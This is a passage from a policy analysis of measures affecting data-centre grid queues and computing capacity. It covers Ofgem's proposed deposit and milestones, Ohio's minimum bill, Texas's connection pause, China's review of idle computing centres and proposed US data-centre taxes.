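A project with a one-in-six chance is worth keeping in the queue at 2.5% but not at 7.5%, whichever of these connection dates it has. The formula uses simple interest, and compounding would raise the figures in the bottom row to 17% and 46%. A letter of credit usually costs less than tying up cash, so using one would lower all the figures.

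The deposit is hardest on firms with the least to gain. Suppose a land developer expects to make £50 million by selling a connected site after three years. To make the deposit worth risking, its chance of success would have to exceed 43% at the lowest fee and 78% at the highest. Ofgem most wants to discourage developers like this one.

The lump-sum deposit screens projects well when they enter the queue, but it gives a developer whose project is failing a reason to stay. Once the developer has paid the deposit, leaving costs it F for certain, while staying costs only the financing and preserves some chance of a refund. It will stay whenever p, its chance of building, exceeds rFT / (V + F). With a three-year wait, this threshold is about 2.5% at the lowest fee and 6.5% at the highest, so a developer whose chance of building has dropped to 10% since it paid the deposit will stay at either fee.

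### Milestones for removing stalled projects

The second half of the package deals with this weakness by requiring developers to prove they are making progress. The milestones below would apply to data centres with at least 10 MW of computing equipment.

| Milestone | Evidence the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| M0.5, soon after accepting an offer | A choice between running the site itself and leasing or selling it, with non-binding evidence of a customer or user |
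| M2, when orders for major equipment normally begin | A real commitment to buy electrical equipment with long delivery times, such as transformers |
| M6, shortly before the final investment decision | An investment-grade credit rating or committed financial support, an independently certified design and, for sites to be leased or sold, a binding customer contract |

Ofgem is inclined to require that the binding contract cover at least 20% of the site's computing capacity for at least a year. A developer that misses a milestone may lose both its place and its deposit.

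A wealthy company could post £71 million for a site it has no plans to use, but it would find it harder to meet the milestones by producing a signed customer and a transformer order. The milestones also give developers a reason to line up customers earlier. A project with a binding contract for 20% of its computing is more likely to fill up after it opens, although the proposal doesn't require it to.

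### How much capacity British data centres use

The developer gets the deposit back when the supply goes live, however little power the site then draws. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* analysed half-hourly readings from 96 data centres served by UK Power Networks, whose area includes much of London and south-east England. From the start of 2023 to April 2026, the sites used just over 20% of their booked capacity. The 12 sites on the highest-voltage connections, which are probably the largest, used only 12%.

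These shares are far below Malaysia's 47% to 59%, but the two are not directly comparable because the British sample includes small server rooms and its averages cover more than three years. Some of the booked supply goes unused because new halls fill gradually, as in Malaysia. Computer Weekly also describes operators booking extra supply in 2023 while they waited up to a year for Nvidia's chips. They had good reason to book extra, because London's authorities had warned in 2022 that developers in the west of the city could wait until 2035 or later for a new connection.

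Computer Weekly infers from the data that operators rushed to beat a "use it or lose it" directive from the regulator in early 2026. Under such a rule, a site can lose booked capacity that it leaves idle. Where a replacement connection might take a decade, that is a much stronger threat than Malaysia's RM8.50 per kilowatt. It also gives operators the same perverse reason to switch machines on. If the directive did cause a rise in use, operators used some of the extra power to keep their claim on the grid.

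### Objections and the wait for a decision

Slaughter and May's *Pay to Stay* (2026) expects the proposals to become "an outright cull" of the queue and says it is unclear what will happen to viable projects. Frontier Economics questions whether a large security is the right test of an early-stage project. A 500 MW development would need roughly £120 million to £360 million, and even with a letter of credit, its developer needs a balance sheet strong enough to back that sum. The consultancy adds that grid and customer timetables differ because a connection can take years to secure.

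The regulator replies that a developer who can't raise the security has probably failed to convince customers and investors as well. This is plausible, but two developers with equally good sites would still face different tests if one had cheaper credit. If a small firm pays 20% a year to finance its deposit instead of 10.95%, the formula raises its break-even chance on a six-year wait at the highest fee from 31% to 42%.

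The deposit modestly reduces returns for projects that are nearly certain to go ahead. In Ofgem's model, it lowers the yearly return from 14.7% to 14.5% in the mildest case (a 2.5% fee and a 2029 connection) and to 13.0% in the harshest (a 7.5% fee and a 2035 connection). Developers might recover some of this loss if the queue moves faster.

Places may be less cheap than claimed, because projects connecting to the transmission network already provide security for the work done on their behalf. In a sample of 19 data centres, this security averaged 11.2%, apparently as a share of capital cost, with a median of 7.9%. A separate reform that Ofgem is considering would cut the average to about 0.2%. If the reform and the fee both go through, the median project in this small sample would secure slightly less in total than it does now, even with the fee at 7.5%. Together, they would shift the burden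 from projects that need expensive grid works to all large projects, in proportion to their size.

Charges elsewhere give little guidance on how large the British deposit should be. Ofgem cites charges of €40,000 per MW in Spain, $50,000 in Texas and about $70,000 at a utility in Georgia, all smaller than the British one. Ofgem understands that the Spanish charge has had limited effect on the data-centre queue there, and the two American charges are recent.

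The consultation closed on 16 September 2026, and the regulator planned to decide before the end of the year. On 28 October the government published its Data Centre Covenant, in which it backs the fee and the milestones. On 21 November, Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) still described the fee as a proposal.

The Covenant estimates that the UK needs 6 GW of AI data-centre capacity by 2030, about three times the current capacity of all its data centres. Ministers intend to use capacity released by departing projects to move "strategic" projects up the queue, and may allow the transfer of connection contracts dated before 2030. Legal 500 notes that the government has not said whether holders must consent or would receive compensation. A developer that might have to hand over its contract will value its place less, which raises its break-even chance just as a larger deposit would. The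 effect is the opposite for the government's chosen projects, so a fee that clears the queue could speed up the construction of AI data centres.

### Ohio's minimum bill

AEP Ohio's rules apply after a customer signs a contract and last for years. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) approved them 5–0 on 9 July 2025, according to its minutes (PUCO, 2025), after a 14-month proceeding. PUCO lists the state's consumer advocate and Walmart among those who signed the settlement with the utility.

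The tariff's main feature is a minimum bill. According to the law firm Vorys, a new data centre above 25 MW must pay a monthly demand charge (a charge on peak draw) on at least a set share of its contracted capacity. This minimum share depends on the site's size and can reach 85%, compared with 65% under the old tariff. Existing data centres fall under the new terms if they expand by more than 25 MW.

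The utility's announcement, *AEP Ohio Proposal on Data Centers to Protect Ohio Consumers*, gives the other main terms. The obligations last 12 years, including four years for the site to build up its load. A customer must prove that it can afford them, and owes an exit fee if it cancels or cannot meet its commitments. The tariff also requires more collateral, so the utility can collect something if a developer's project company fails.

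At an illustrative demand charge of $10 per kilowatt per month, a site that contracts for 100 MW and peaks at 50 MW would pay for 85 MW once the minimum applied in full. That is $850,000 a month, including $350,000 for capacity it does not use. Under the old 65% minimum, the unused capacity would have cost $150,000 a month. Over the eight years after the ramp-up, the site would owe at least $81.6 million even if it drew no power. That is a serious liability for a speculator, and much larger than any sum Malaysia could collect from the same site.

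For a company that has already built, the extra $350,000 a month is still a small expense. It comes to $4.2 million a year, about 0.5% of the yardstick site's yearly cost. The minimum also makes additional power cheaper. An operator that peaks at 50 MW but pays for 85 can add 35 MW and pay only for the energy, because its demand charge stays the same. Ohio's rule therefore gives operators a stronger reason to fill empty halls than Malaysia's does.

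In its order, the commission justified separate terms for data centres on the grounds that they carry industry-wide risks "that are not present with other types of customers" (quoted by the research institute EPRI). If AI demand fell short of expectations, many data centres could leave at once, and households would have to pay for the substations.

Manufacturers opposed the plan. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *PUCO Approves Data Center Tariff, Opens Door to Discriminatory Tariffs* (2025) calls it discriminatory and poorly evidenced, and predicts that it will discourage investment. The association's expert witness had testified that the tariff could create billions of dollars in new costs for customers. A month later, the association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) noted that the utility's parent company had told investors that contractual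 minimums were helping to raise its revenue. A minimum bill has to bring in money from data centres to protect other customers, so higher revenue doesn't settle the argument. The effect on other customers depends on whether regulators later use that money to hold down their rates or let the utility build more than it needs.

### What a fall in requests would mean

Developers are likely to request less capacity from a utility that imposes terms like these. A drop in the total doesn't by itself show that speculation was the problem, though supporters can cite it as proof, because the total also falls when serious developers move elsewhere or decide to generate their own power.

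Tracking individual projects would provide better evidence. A developer that relocates will file a similar request with another utility, perhaps in a neighbouring state. One that switches to on-site generation will keep the same land and apply for gas turbine permits. The developer of a speculative project will do neither, although if several developers had pitched the same project to one customer, a single request for it may remain elsewhere.

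Relocating is becoming less attractive as other utilities copy the idea. According to EPRI, Virginia's main utility, Dominion, proposed a separate rate class in 2025 for users of 25 MW or more, with 14-year contracts and an exit fee. Companies can still generate power on site if they can get turbines and fuel.

Whichever of these explanations is right, the tariff does little to restrain AI. Speculative projects would never have run any chips, and projects that move elsewhere or generate their own power still run them. The tariff reduces computing only if it makes a real project unprofitable everywhere, which a cost of around 0.5% a year will rarely do.

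### Texas and the pause of August 2026

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, it requires users of 75 MW or more to disclose information and to cut their consumption when the grid needs it. The $50,000 per MW that Ofgem cites for Texas comes from the state utility commission's rules for connecting large users under the Act. For a 100 MW site, this is $5 million, or about a sixth of the lowest fee proposed in Britain. With the British model's project values and a three-year wait, any developer with more than about a 2% chance of building would still find it worthwhile to keep a place in the queue with a deposit of that size.

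By August 2026 the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had requests for 474 GW of new connections. About 90% of this was for data centres, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig puts the total at more than five times the state's record peak demand.

On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data-centre project seeking a connection and barred further approvals until it was finished. Developers would have to disclose their water use, tax breaks, cooling technology and owners, according to E&E News' *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold*, and the state would refuse to connect any project that failed to comply. ERCOT suspended Batch Zero, its first joint study of large projects, for which developers had submitted about 205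 GW of projects, according to Bracewell (2026). ERCOT later said it would finish the audit in December and no large data centre would get approval before the November elections, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

After the utility commission acted on 20 August, the law firm Pillsbury played down the interruption, writing that Texas had adopted a stricter test of readiness rather than halted data-centre development. Developers may have to show contracts, purchase commitments and financial documents, much as they would under Britain's proposed milestones. Sites already connected could keep operating throughout.

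Charges in Texas did not prevent a stop, but this is weak evidence that charges cannot do so. The security was small and new, and many of the requests may predate it. A deposit as large as Britain's might have kept the queue short enough for ERCOT to study. Even so, much of what the governor wanted to know had little to do with speculation. A developer's willingness to risk $5 million does not show how much water its site will use, who owns the site, or whether the public wants it.

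Ohio took the same steps in the opposite order. AEP Ohio had stopped accepting new data-centre connections before it had the tariff. When the commission approved the tariff, it ordered AEP Ohio to lift the moratorium. The charge gave the utility enough protection to start connecting data centres again.

A pause is also worse than a deposit at separating serious projects from speculative ones, because it delays both. If a developer has already spent $200 million on a site and finances it at 10.95% a year, a four-month wait costs it about $7.3 million. That is more than the $5 million security on 100 MW, and the developer cannot get it refunded. A speculator that has spent almost nothing can wait for the audit to finish at almost no cost.

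## China's review of underused computing centres

In the spring of 2025 China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), began a national review of computing centres because local governments had built more of them than they could fill. Unlike Malaysia and Ohio, which put a price on unused power capacity, the NDRC relied mainly on requiring approval for projects, so that it could stop wasteful ones before construction. It did not aim to slow AI, and China's AI computing capacity has grown very fast since.

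### Why local governments overbuilt

The boom dates from 2022, when the central government launched Eastern Data, Western Computing, a project to host data centres for eastern customers in western regions with cheap energy. Low use was already a known problem in the west, and an earlier national plan, reported by China Daily, had aimed to raise the utilisation of data centres there from 30% to more than 50% by 2025.

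Local officials saw the project as a way to attract investment and raise their own standing, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*. They offered subsidies, cheap rent and tax breaks, and provinces outside the chosen hubs joined in. *全国500座智算中心* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, explains that they kept going after the low use became public because local governments are judged on money invested, racks installed and petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second). Operators track the hours of chip time they sell and the cost of producing a million tokens. An official can therefore be judged successful for commissioning a half-empty centre that loses money for the firm running it.

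Many centres also had the wrong equipment or location. *算力供给要避免“一哄而上”* (Study Times, 2026) reports that companies backed by local governments had bought mid-range and low-end chips that could not keep up with large AI models. Study Times is the newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains Communist Party officials. *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (Guo, 2026), a commentary for the financial outlet Yicai, adds that centres with Nvidia or Huawei chips run close to full while most of those with lesser brands stand idle. Western China has 32.6% of the country's AI computing capacity, but a market estimate cited by Guo puts its share of demand at 11%.

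A Reuters review of government procurement documents, published in July 2025, found that state investment in these centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion (about $3.4 billion) in 2024. Investment in 2025 had reached 12.4 billion yuan by the time of the review. Reuters also counted more than 100 cancelled projects in the previous 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023.

Investment grew faster than cancellations. There were between four and five cancellations per billion yuan invested in 2023 and about three in the later 18-month period, so the jump in cancellations is weak evidence of a collapse in confidence. It is also poor evidence that the review worked, since most of the later period came before the review.

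### What the utilisation figures measure

The Chinese commentary *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (心智观察所, 2026) lists five things that people in the industry call utilisation: the share of racks with equipment in them, the share of that equipment switched on, how hard the chips work, how much of that work advances a training run, and how much of the computing earns money. The first section's distinction between electricity and chip utilisation is a simpler version of this list.

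| Figure | What it covers | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 71.4%, June 2026 | Racks with equipment, nationwide | Study Times |
| 36.8%, 2025 | Hours of AI chip time used, out of hours available | A think tank under the industry ministry |
| About 30% | Average use of computing power at AI centres | An estimate by the technology firm Inspur |
| 20–30%, mid-2025 | Not specified | Four unnamed sources, Reuters |
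| 10–15% | General-purpose centres run by companies | Guo |
| Up to 80% idle | Data centres of every kind | An estimate cited by JPMorgan |

The highest and lowest figures are compatible. If 71.4% of racks hold equipment and that equipment is busy 30% of the time, only 21% of the planned capacity is in use. The 心智观察所 commentary cites one western centre, designed for about a thousand AI chips, where under half the racks are filled and under 30% of the installed servers' capacity is used, so less than 15% of the designed capacity is in use. The centre costs more than 30 million yuan a year to run, which is at least 200,000 yuan for each chip's worth of computing used.

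The 36.8% is the most precise of these numbers because the think tank behind it, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), stated that 1.4 billion of 3.8 billion available chip-hours were used in 2025. But CAICT's count probably leaves out many of the chips that large internet companies own. About 434,000 chips would supply 3.8 billion hours if they were available all year. According to am730's *首份AI及能源發展年度報告 全國算力用電量年均增逾千億度* (2026), China had 42 AI clusters with more than 10,000 chips each by the end of 2025, and those alone would account for nearly all of the 434,000. The internet companies' chips are the busiest in the country, so the true national average is likely to be higher.

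The Reuters range is weaker evidence because the four people behind it may have had different measures in mind. The JPMorgan figure mixes AI centres with old storage halls. Guo compares China's 36.8% with a 1% vacancy rate in North American data centres, but vacancy measures space without a tenant, and a fully let building can still contain many idle chips.

Chen Yili, an engineer at CAICT, told a conference in June 2025 that the industry ministry had licensed at least 7,000 computing centres. That total must include many ordinary data centres, because Huxiu puts the number of AI centres in use a year later at just over 500, with nearly 400 more planned or under construction.

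### The 2025 review step by step

The clearest official threshold predates the review. The central government's 2024 action plan for green data centres set a target of at least 60% rack occupancy nationwide by the end of 2025. It also said that a city should in principle plan no new large data centres if occupancy was below 50% in those already running there for more than a year. Because the rule counts filled racks rather than how much the servers are used, a city at 48% could reach the threshold by installing cheap servers that nobody needs.

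The review began with a national survey. Trivium China's *NDRC probes AI data center boom amid inefficiency concerns* (2025) relays a Chinese press report of 16 April that the NDRC was examining AI data centres across the country. A notice from Shanghai's economy and information commission (2025), dated the next day, confirms that the NDRC and two other central bodies had ordered the survey. Operators had to list centres that were finished, under construction or planned as of the end of March, and report investment, rack occupancy, energy efficiency, the number of chips and the share made in China. They had until 22 April to reply.

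The notice's stated purpose is to improve planning and match supply more closely to demand. It sets no minimum level of use and no penalty for idle equipment, but it says companies will be held accountable for false figures. Operators supplied the data themselves, and any that expected low occupancy to count against their next project had a reason to overstate it.

Reuters reported that the assessment had already led to two tougher steps: closer scrutiny of new projects planned after 20 March 2025, and a ban on local governments taking part in small computing projects. Its account of the review drew on two unnamed sources and a document its reporters had seen, but it did not say which of them supported these two points. The ban would complement the 2024 plan, which restrained large projects in cities with half-empty computing centres but left small projects as the obvious way to keep building.

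Another unnamed person told Reuters how the NDRC planned to screen applications. A developer would need a customer's agreement to buy computing power, and the project would have to meet a minimum utilisation ratio. The person gave no figures for either test, and the NDRC did not respond to Reuters. It is unclear whether the ratio refers to racks or chips, or what happens if an approved centre falls short. The ratio for an unbuilt centre is only a forecast unless someone checks actual use later.

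The purchase agreement shows little about demand if a state-owned firm signs it to help its own city's project. A project manager at a server company told Reuters that investors and local governments build centres expecting state bodies to be the buyers. Britain's proposed milestones have a similar problem, but a private customer there at least risks its own money.

Central control has since tightened further. The Russian edition of Inc. (2026), summarising Bloomberg and its research arm BloombergNEF, reports that large projects now need central approval before construction. Operators in the eight national hubs must also keep their centres at a set level of use, though the summary does not give the level.

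### A market for spare computing

The government also wants idle centres to find customers elsewhere. Its action plan for linking computing power sets targets for "public" capacity, meaning capacity offered to outside users. The plan calls for the leading companies' public capacity to be connected by 2026, and for nearly all public capacity to be linked through standard connections by 2028. Reuters reported that the industry ministry was working with the three state telecoms companies on a platform to sell this capacity.

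A customer would state how much computing it needs and let the platform choose the site. This is difficult because a program written for Nvidia's chips does not run on Huawei's without rework, and connecting different makes of chip can greatly reduce their efficiency, according to Guo. Distance is another obstacle because it adds delay. The NDRC (2026) said at a June press conference that delays between the hubs, and from each province to the hubs, had fallen to 20 milliseconds or less by the end of 2025. Guo reports delays of up to 100 milliseconds between some regions and Shanghai. The figures may differ because the NDRC measured delay on the main cables, while Guo measured it over the whole route to a user.

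By the end of 2025 the national trial platform could direct 110,000 PFLOPS, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). That is about 7% of the country's 1.59 million PFLOPS of AI computing. 聯合新聞網's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%* (2026) reports that the official marketplace had more than 10,000 registered companies and over 2,000 products by September 2026. These figures don't measure how much computing customers bought.

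The network will also involve new construction. Interfax's *КНР за пять лет вложит $295 млрд в строительство национальной сети дата-центров*, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, describes an early plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on linked data centres.

### Vouchers, energy limits and power prices

Cities began issuing computing vouchers in 2023. A voucher pays part of an AI company's computing bill, up to 50% in some Yangtze delta cities. *Competition in the computing power investment sector intensifies* (2026), a trade-site article prompted by a warning from the state news agency Xinhua, says southern coastal cities offer a company up to 10 million yuan a year, ten times the limit in north-eastern provincial capitals. With the first section's illustrative elasticity of −0.5, halving the price would raise use by about 41%.

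Vouchers work only where there is demand for computing. The article describes a manufacturing city that introduced them because its neighbours had, but few companies redeemed them. In other places, they attracted shell companies that wanted the subsidy but kept their staff and technology in another city. Since November 2025, some data centres that use Chinese chips have also received electricity subsidies of up to 50%, according to The Strategist. The subsidies help offset the cost of running less efficient hardware.

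Energy rules have a slight opposite effect. In May 2026 the industry ministry put computing facilities on the same inspection list as steel and cement, with mandatory limits on energy consumption, according to Dialogue Earth's *China calls for supervision of energy use and emissions in AI infrastructure* (2026). The usual measure of a data centre's energy efficiency is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.6, cooling and other overheads add 60% to the electricity used by the computing equipment.

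Beijing's 2024–2027 plan for existing data centres sets a power usage effectiveness (PUE) threshold of 1.35 for sites that use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours a year. The city monitors sites above the threshold and pays up to 1,200 yuan for upgrades per tonne of coal equivalent saved. For a centre whose equipment draws a steady 10 MW, cutting PUE from 1.6 to 1.35 would save 21.9 million kilowatt-hours a year. Counting only the energy in the electricity itself, this equals about 2,700 tonnes of coal equivalent, for a payment of at most 3.2 million yuan.

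A surcharge on inefficient sites can give operators a much stronger incentive than such a payment. Suppose, for illustration, that a city adds 0.2 yuan to each kilowatt-hour when PUE is between 1.35 and 1.8, and 0.5 yuan when it is higher. At a PUE of 1.6, the same centre uses 140 million kilowatt-hours and owes 28 million yuan a year, which it can avoid by lowering its PUE to 1.35. Because the higher rate applies to every kilowatt-hour, the annual bill would jump from about 32 million yuan just below a PUE of 1.8 to 79 million just above it.

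An efficiency surcharge penalises some underused centres by accident, because cooling systems waste proportionally more power in a half-empty hall, but it doesn't penalise idle or badly used chips. The Sino-German Energy Partnership's *Current Development and related policies of energy efficiency in Chinas data centres* makes the general criticism that Chinese rules focus on the building and lack efficiency standards for the computing equipment, which uses most of the electricity. The yardstick AI site from the first section, with overheads of 14%, would pay no surcharge regardless of how much computing it did.

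Beijing's current plan offers support to owners who convert inefficient data centres into AI computing centres. The city government's 2021 plan also called for AI centres to replace data storage centres, and it set minimum tax yields for centres that serve outside customers, at 30,000 to 80,000 yuan per rack each year depending on the district. Owners would struggle to meet that minimum with empty racks, and a busy AI tenant would make it easier.

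### Whether use rose and building slowed

Rack occupancy was 71.4% in June 2026, above the 60% target for the end of 2025. There is no comparable figure from before the review, so it is unclear how much of any improvement came from it. Only seven provinces were above 75%, according to 聯合新聞網. There is no 2026 figure for chips. Guo's October 2026 article presents 36.8% as the current rate, but that is CAICT's figure for 2025.

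Construction did not slow overall. AI computing capacity reached 2,185 exaflops (thousands of petaflops) in June 2026, up 177% in a year. 钛媒体's *今年前7个月数据中心亿元中标大单超158个，呈现八大趋势* (2026), based on an incomplete search of public tenders, found that data-centre contracts worth at least 100 million yuan rose by more than 18% in both number and value in the first seven months of 2026. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, July 2026) described a nationwide scramble in which towns and counties were winning investment from big cities. The NDRC may have blocked many bad projects, but other projects, good or bad, more than replaced them.

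The trade-site article describes two ways in which some building continued under a different label. In the first, a private company builds the centre and leases out the computing, and in return agrees to attract businesses to the area, so the local government gets its centre without formally building one. In the second, a state-owned firm buys servers and rents them to local businesses without applying to build a "computing centre". The head of one such firm said openly that this got round the central guidance. A ban on local governments' small projects would cover neither arrangement.

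Rising demand makes the review even harder to judge, because an AI boom would fill empty centres with or without it. A Tencent cloud executive, who has a commercial interest in saying so, said that demand was growing three times as fast as supply, according to the Russian agency Prime (2026). Guo reports a 17% shortage of advanced computing, based on demand of 2,576.5 exaflops in 2026. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* gives the same exaflop figure as a forecast of China's computing capacity, so Guo's shortage may only be the growth in capacity expected by the end of the year.

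Racks can also sit empty because chips are scarce. *中國資料中心容量世界第二 僅次美國* (World Journal, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs found Chinese customers were moving into new data-centre space more slowly than expected, partly because both imported and domestic chips were in short supply. A purchase agreement shows that a centre has customers, but it would not prevent vacancies caused by a chip shortage.

In November 2026 Study Times was still publishing warnings about computing centres without customers, a month after President Xi Jinping, visiting a computing hub, cautioned against blind competition. But in July the NDRC had cited estimates of 4 trillion yuan (about $600 billion) in new investment in computing networks by 2030, according to The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026).

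The relevant measure for restraint is the amount of AI computing in use, not the share of capacity in use. If 30% of China's AI computing capacity was in use in both June 2025 and June 2026, the amount in use still rose from about 237 to 656 exaflops. Had the review doubled the share to 60%, the amount would have reached 1,311 exaflops. Like Malaysia's charge, the review increases AI computing if it succeeds in filling idle machines. Higher use could limit computing only if it replaced new construction, but because chips are scarce and demand is rising, it mostly comes on top of it.

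China's administrative tools are more relevant to restraining compute than the results of its review. The central government has ordered operators to declare their chips, a requirement Malaysia is still drafting a law to impose. It also approves or rejects large projects before construction. A government that wanted to cap compute would need both powers. It would also need a way to deal with relabelling, since Chinese local officials and state firms relabelled their projects even when Beijing was asking them only to build where there were customers.

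## Taxes on data-centre revenue and hardware in the United States and Alberta

Unlike China's government, the US government does not centrally approve or reject large computing projects. In the second half of 2026, four senators proposed new federal charges on the data-centre industry or an end to existing tax breaks. None of the proposals has become law. All four senators want to raise money for communities or end subsidies, rather than slow AI. The Canadian province of Alberta is due to start charging a levy on computer hardware on 31 December 2026.

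### The Senate proposals after the November elections

The table is based on two law-firm briefings, Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) and Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026).

| Senator | Main measure | Form in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ron Wyden, Democrat | Excise tax on data-centre gross receipts, rate undecided | White paper in August, then a discussion draft of a bill |
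| Ruben Gallego, Democrat | 10% excise tax on data-centre gross revenue | Policy white paper |
| Bernie Moreno, Republican | Excise tax equal to any state or local incentive | Introduced bill, the RECLAIM Act |
| Mark Warner, Democrat | No immediate tax write-off for AI data centres | Introduced bill, S. 5054 |

Democrats won both houses in November, and Wyden will chair the Senate Finance Committee, which handles tax. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Moreno and Warner will have to reintroduce theirs in January 2027. Akin expects the Democrats to hold 55 or 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so the Democrats would need four or five Republican votes, and then President Trump's signature.

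Mayer Brown thinks a data-centre tax is unlikely to pass on its own but could be added to a bill that Congress has to pass. The next highways law, for example, needs more than $100 billion in new revenue, and Congress must raise the debt limit in the second half of 2027.

Ending tax breaks has wider support than a new tax. Republican Josh Hawley has a bill to exclude data centres from Opportunity Zones, which reduce capital gains tax on investments in designated poor areas. A House bill announced in September would do the same for sites above 50 MW and also deny them the immediate write-off (Congressman Chris Pappas, *Pappas Helps Introduce New Legislation to Stop Tax Giveaways for Data Centers*, 2026). Members have an electoral reason to act, since voters favoured limits on data centres in 52 of the 53 local ballot measures decided by mid-November, according to Akin.

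### What Wyden's tax would cover

Wyden's August white paper, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), describes a tax at a "low single-digit rate" on operators' gross receipts, which are everything they take in from customers before subtracting costs. The operator is the company that runs the site and can sell its services, even if another company owns the building. According to Mayer Brown, the later draft leaves the rate open but makes it higher for data centres that hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) use.

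The white paper exempts internet infrastructure, small corporate IT departments, and small local operators that do not sell to a hyperscaler. It also reduces the tax on older equipment for all but the largest companies. If a site holds $1 million of assets from 2023 and $4 million from 2025, its tax falls by 20%.

The white paper proposes a deemed minimum for the largest companies, so that they also pay tax on computing they do for themselves. The tax authority would add up part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, a year's rent, wages and electricity, and a profit markup typical of the technology industry. It would then tax this total or the site's actual receipts, whichever was higher.

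The yardstick site's yearly cost of $850 million is a reasonable stand-in for its deemed receipts, since the two cover much the same items. At an illustrative rate of 3%, a large company would owe $25.5 million a year on the site even if it used every chip for training and sold nothing. The deemed minimum therefore taxes research compute, but at the same rate as computing for customers.

The minimum could apply to any company with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets, or about 570 MW of computing equipment at Epoch AI's figures for construction costs. It could also apply where one customer buys more than half of a site's services and spends at least $2 billion a year across all data centres. At $8.5 million per megawatt a year, that would rent about 235 MW. An AI developer could easily rent that much without owning any data centres.

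The white paper does not define a "small" operator or specify how much of the asset cost counts or how large the markup would be. Its proposed tax would cover services that data centres in orbit sell to US customers, but the paper leaves open what to do about ordinary data centres abroad.

### Why a receipts tax weighs more than its rate

Suppose a firm has revenue R and profit margin m, so its profit is mR. A tax at rate t on revenue costs tR. The share of profit that the tax takes is

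tR / mR = t / m.

| Profit margin | Share of profit a 3% tax takes | Share of profit a 10% tax takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 200% |
| 10% | 30% | 100% |
| 15% | 20% | 67% |
| 40% | 7.5% | 25% |

Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson make the same point in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*. They say a 4% receipts tax can take 40% or even 200% of a firm's net income, which corresponds to profit margins of 10% and 2%. A firm that makes a loss owes no profit tax that year but still owes a receipts tax.

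The formula assumes that the firm can't raise its prices. To keep its profit unchanged, it would have to raise them by t / (1 − t), which is 3.1% for a 3% tax and 11.1% for a 10% tax. How much of the tax it can pass on to customers depends on incidence, as the first section explained. A cloud company with a ten-year fixed-price contract may be unable to pass on any of it.

### Could total tax exceed profits?

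Michel (2026) claims that Senator Wyden's AI tax could push data centres' tax rates above 100%. Michel works at the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours low taxes. He starts from a Tax Foundation (2025) model of a $1 billion data centre with $220 million in revenue and $33 million in pretax profit, a 15% margin. Existing federal, state and local taxes take between 24% of that profit in Charlotte, North Carolina, and 80% in Santa Clara County, California. Most of this is property and electricity taxes.

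Michel then adds a 3% receipts tax, which costs $6.6 million, or 20% of profit. This brings the total to 44% in Charlotte and 100% in Santa Clara. When he lowers the margin to 10%, the total exceeds 100% in four of the model's 12 locations and 90% in eight.

Michel's arithmetic is right, but some of his assumptions push the result up. Companies can usually deduct an excise tax when calculating taxable profit. At the 21% federal corporate rate, the deduction would reduce the cost from $6.6 million to $5.2 million and the Santa Clara total to 96%. Michel also applies the tax in full to an established site, where some of the equipment might predate 2024, and assumes that customers pay none of the tax.

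The Santa Clara result also depends on how he measures profit. The government takes every dollar only if the $33 million is profit before property tax, which companies normally subtract before they report pretax profit. A firm that reported a 15% margin in its ordinary accounts would therefore be better off than the one in his example.

At 3%, then, total tax exceeds profit only for low-margin operators in places that already tax data centres heavily. But on Michel's method, Gallego's 10% rate would take 67% of the model firm's profit. That would bring total tax to 91% of profit even in Charlotte, the cheapest location in the model, and to more than 100% wherever existing taxes take more than a third. With the deduction, the total in Charlotte would fall to about 77%.

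Michel also argues that a revenue tax falls hardest on weaker firms, although Wyden wants to tax the strongest. The later draft partly addresses this objection by setting a higher rate for hyperscalers. If a hyperscaler has a 40% margin and a smaller rival has a 10% margin, the hyperscaler's rate would have to be four times the rival's to take the same share of profit. But the higher rate applies to the data centres that hyperscalers use, so a small operator whose main tenant is a hyperscaler could have to pay it. At a 10% margin, a 5% rate would take half of that operator's profit unless its contract let it pass the tax on.

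### The case for taxing data centres

Supporters point first to household electricity bills. Jacobs reports in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb* that Warren, who released the draft with Wyden, had earlier called for an excise on data centres in which "the bigger the data center, the more they pay". Warren wants families to recover some of what they pay for electricity. Gallego told reporters that residents should be "held harmless" for the cost of nearby data centres, according to Phoenix New Times' *Gallego strikes middle ground on 'necessary evil' Arizona data centers*. Akin cites federal data showing that residential power prices have risen more than 10% since 2024, although the increase has many causes besides data centres.

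A receipts tax is a poor match for this complaint because two sites with equal revenue would pay the same, even if one ran on its own power plant and the other forced the local utility to build new lines. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) asked Wyden's staff to consider adding a tax on data centres' energy use, which the government could adjust for owners who brought residential rates down by at least 1%. Senator Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) proposes to stop subsidising projects that leave communities with the costs and to reward efficient ones.

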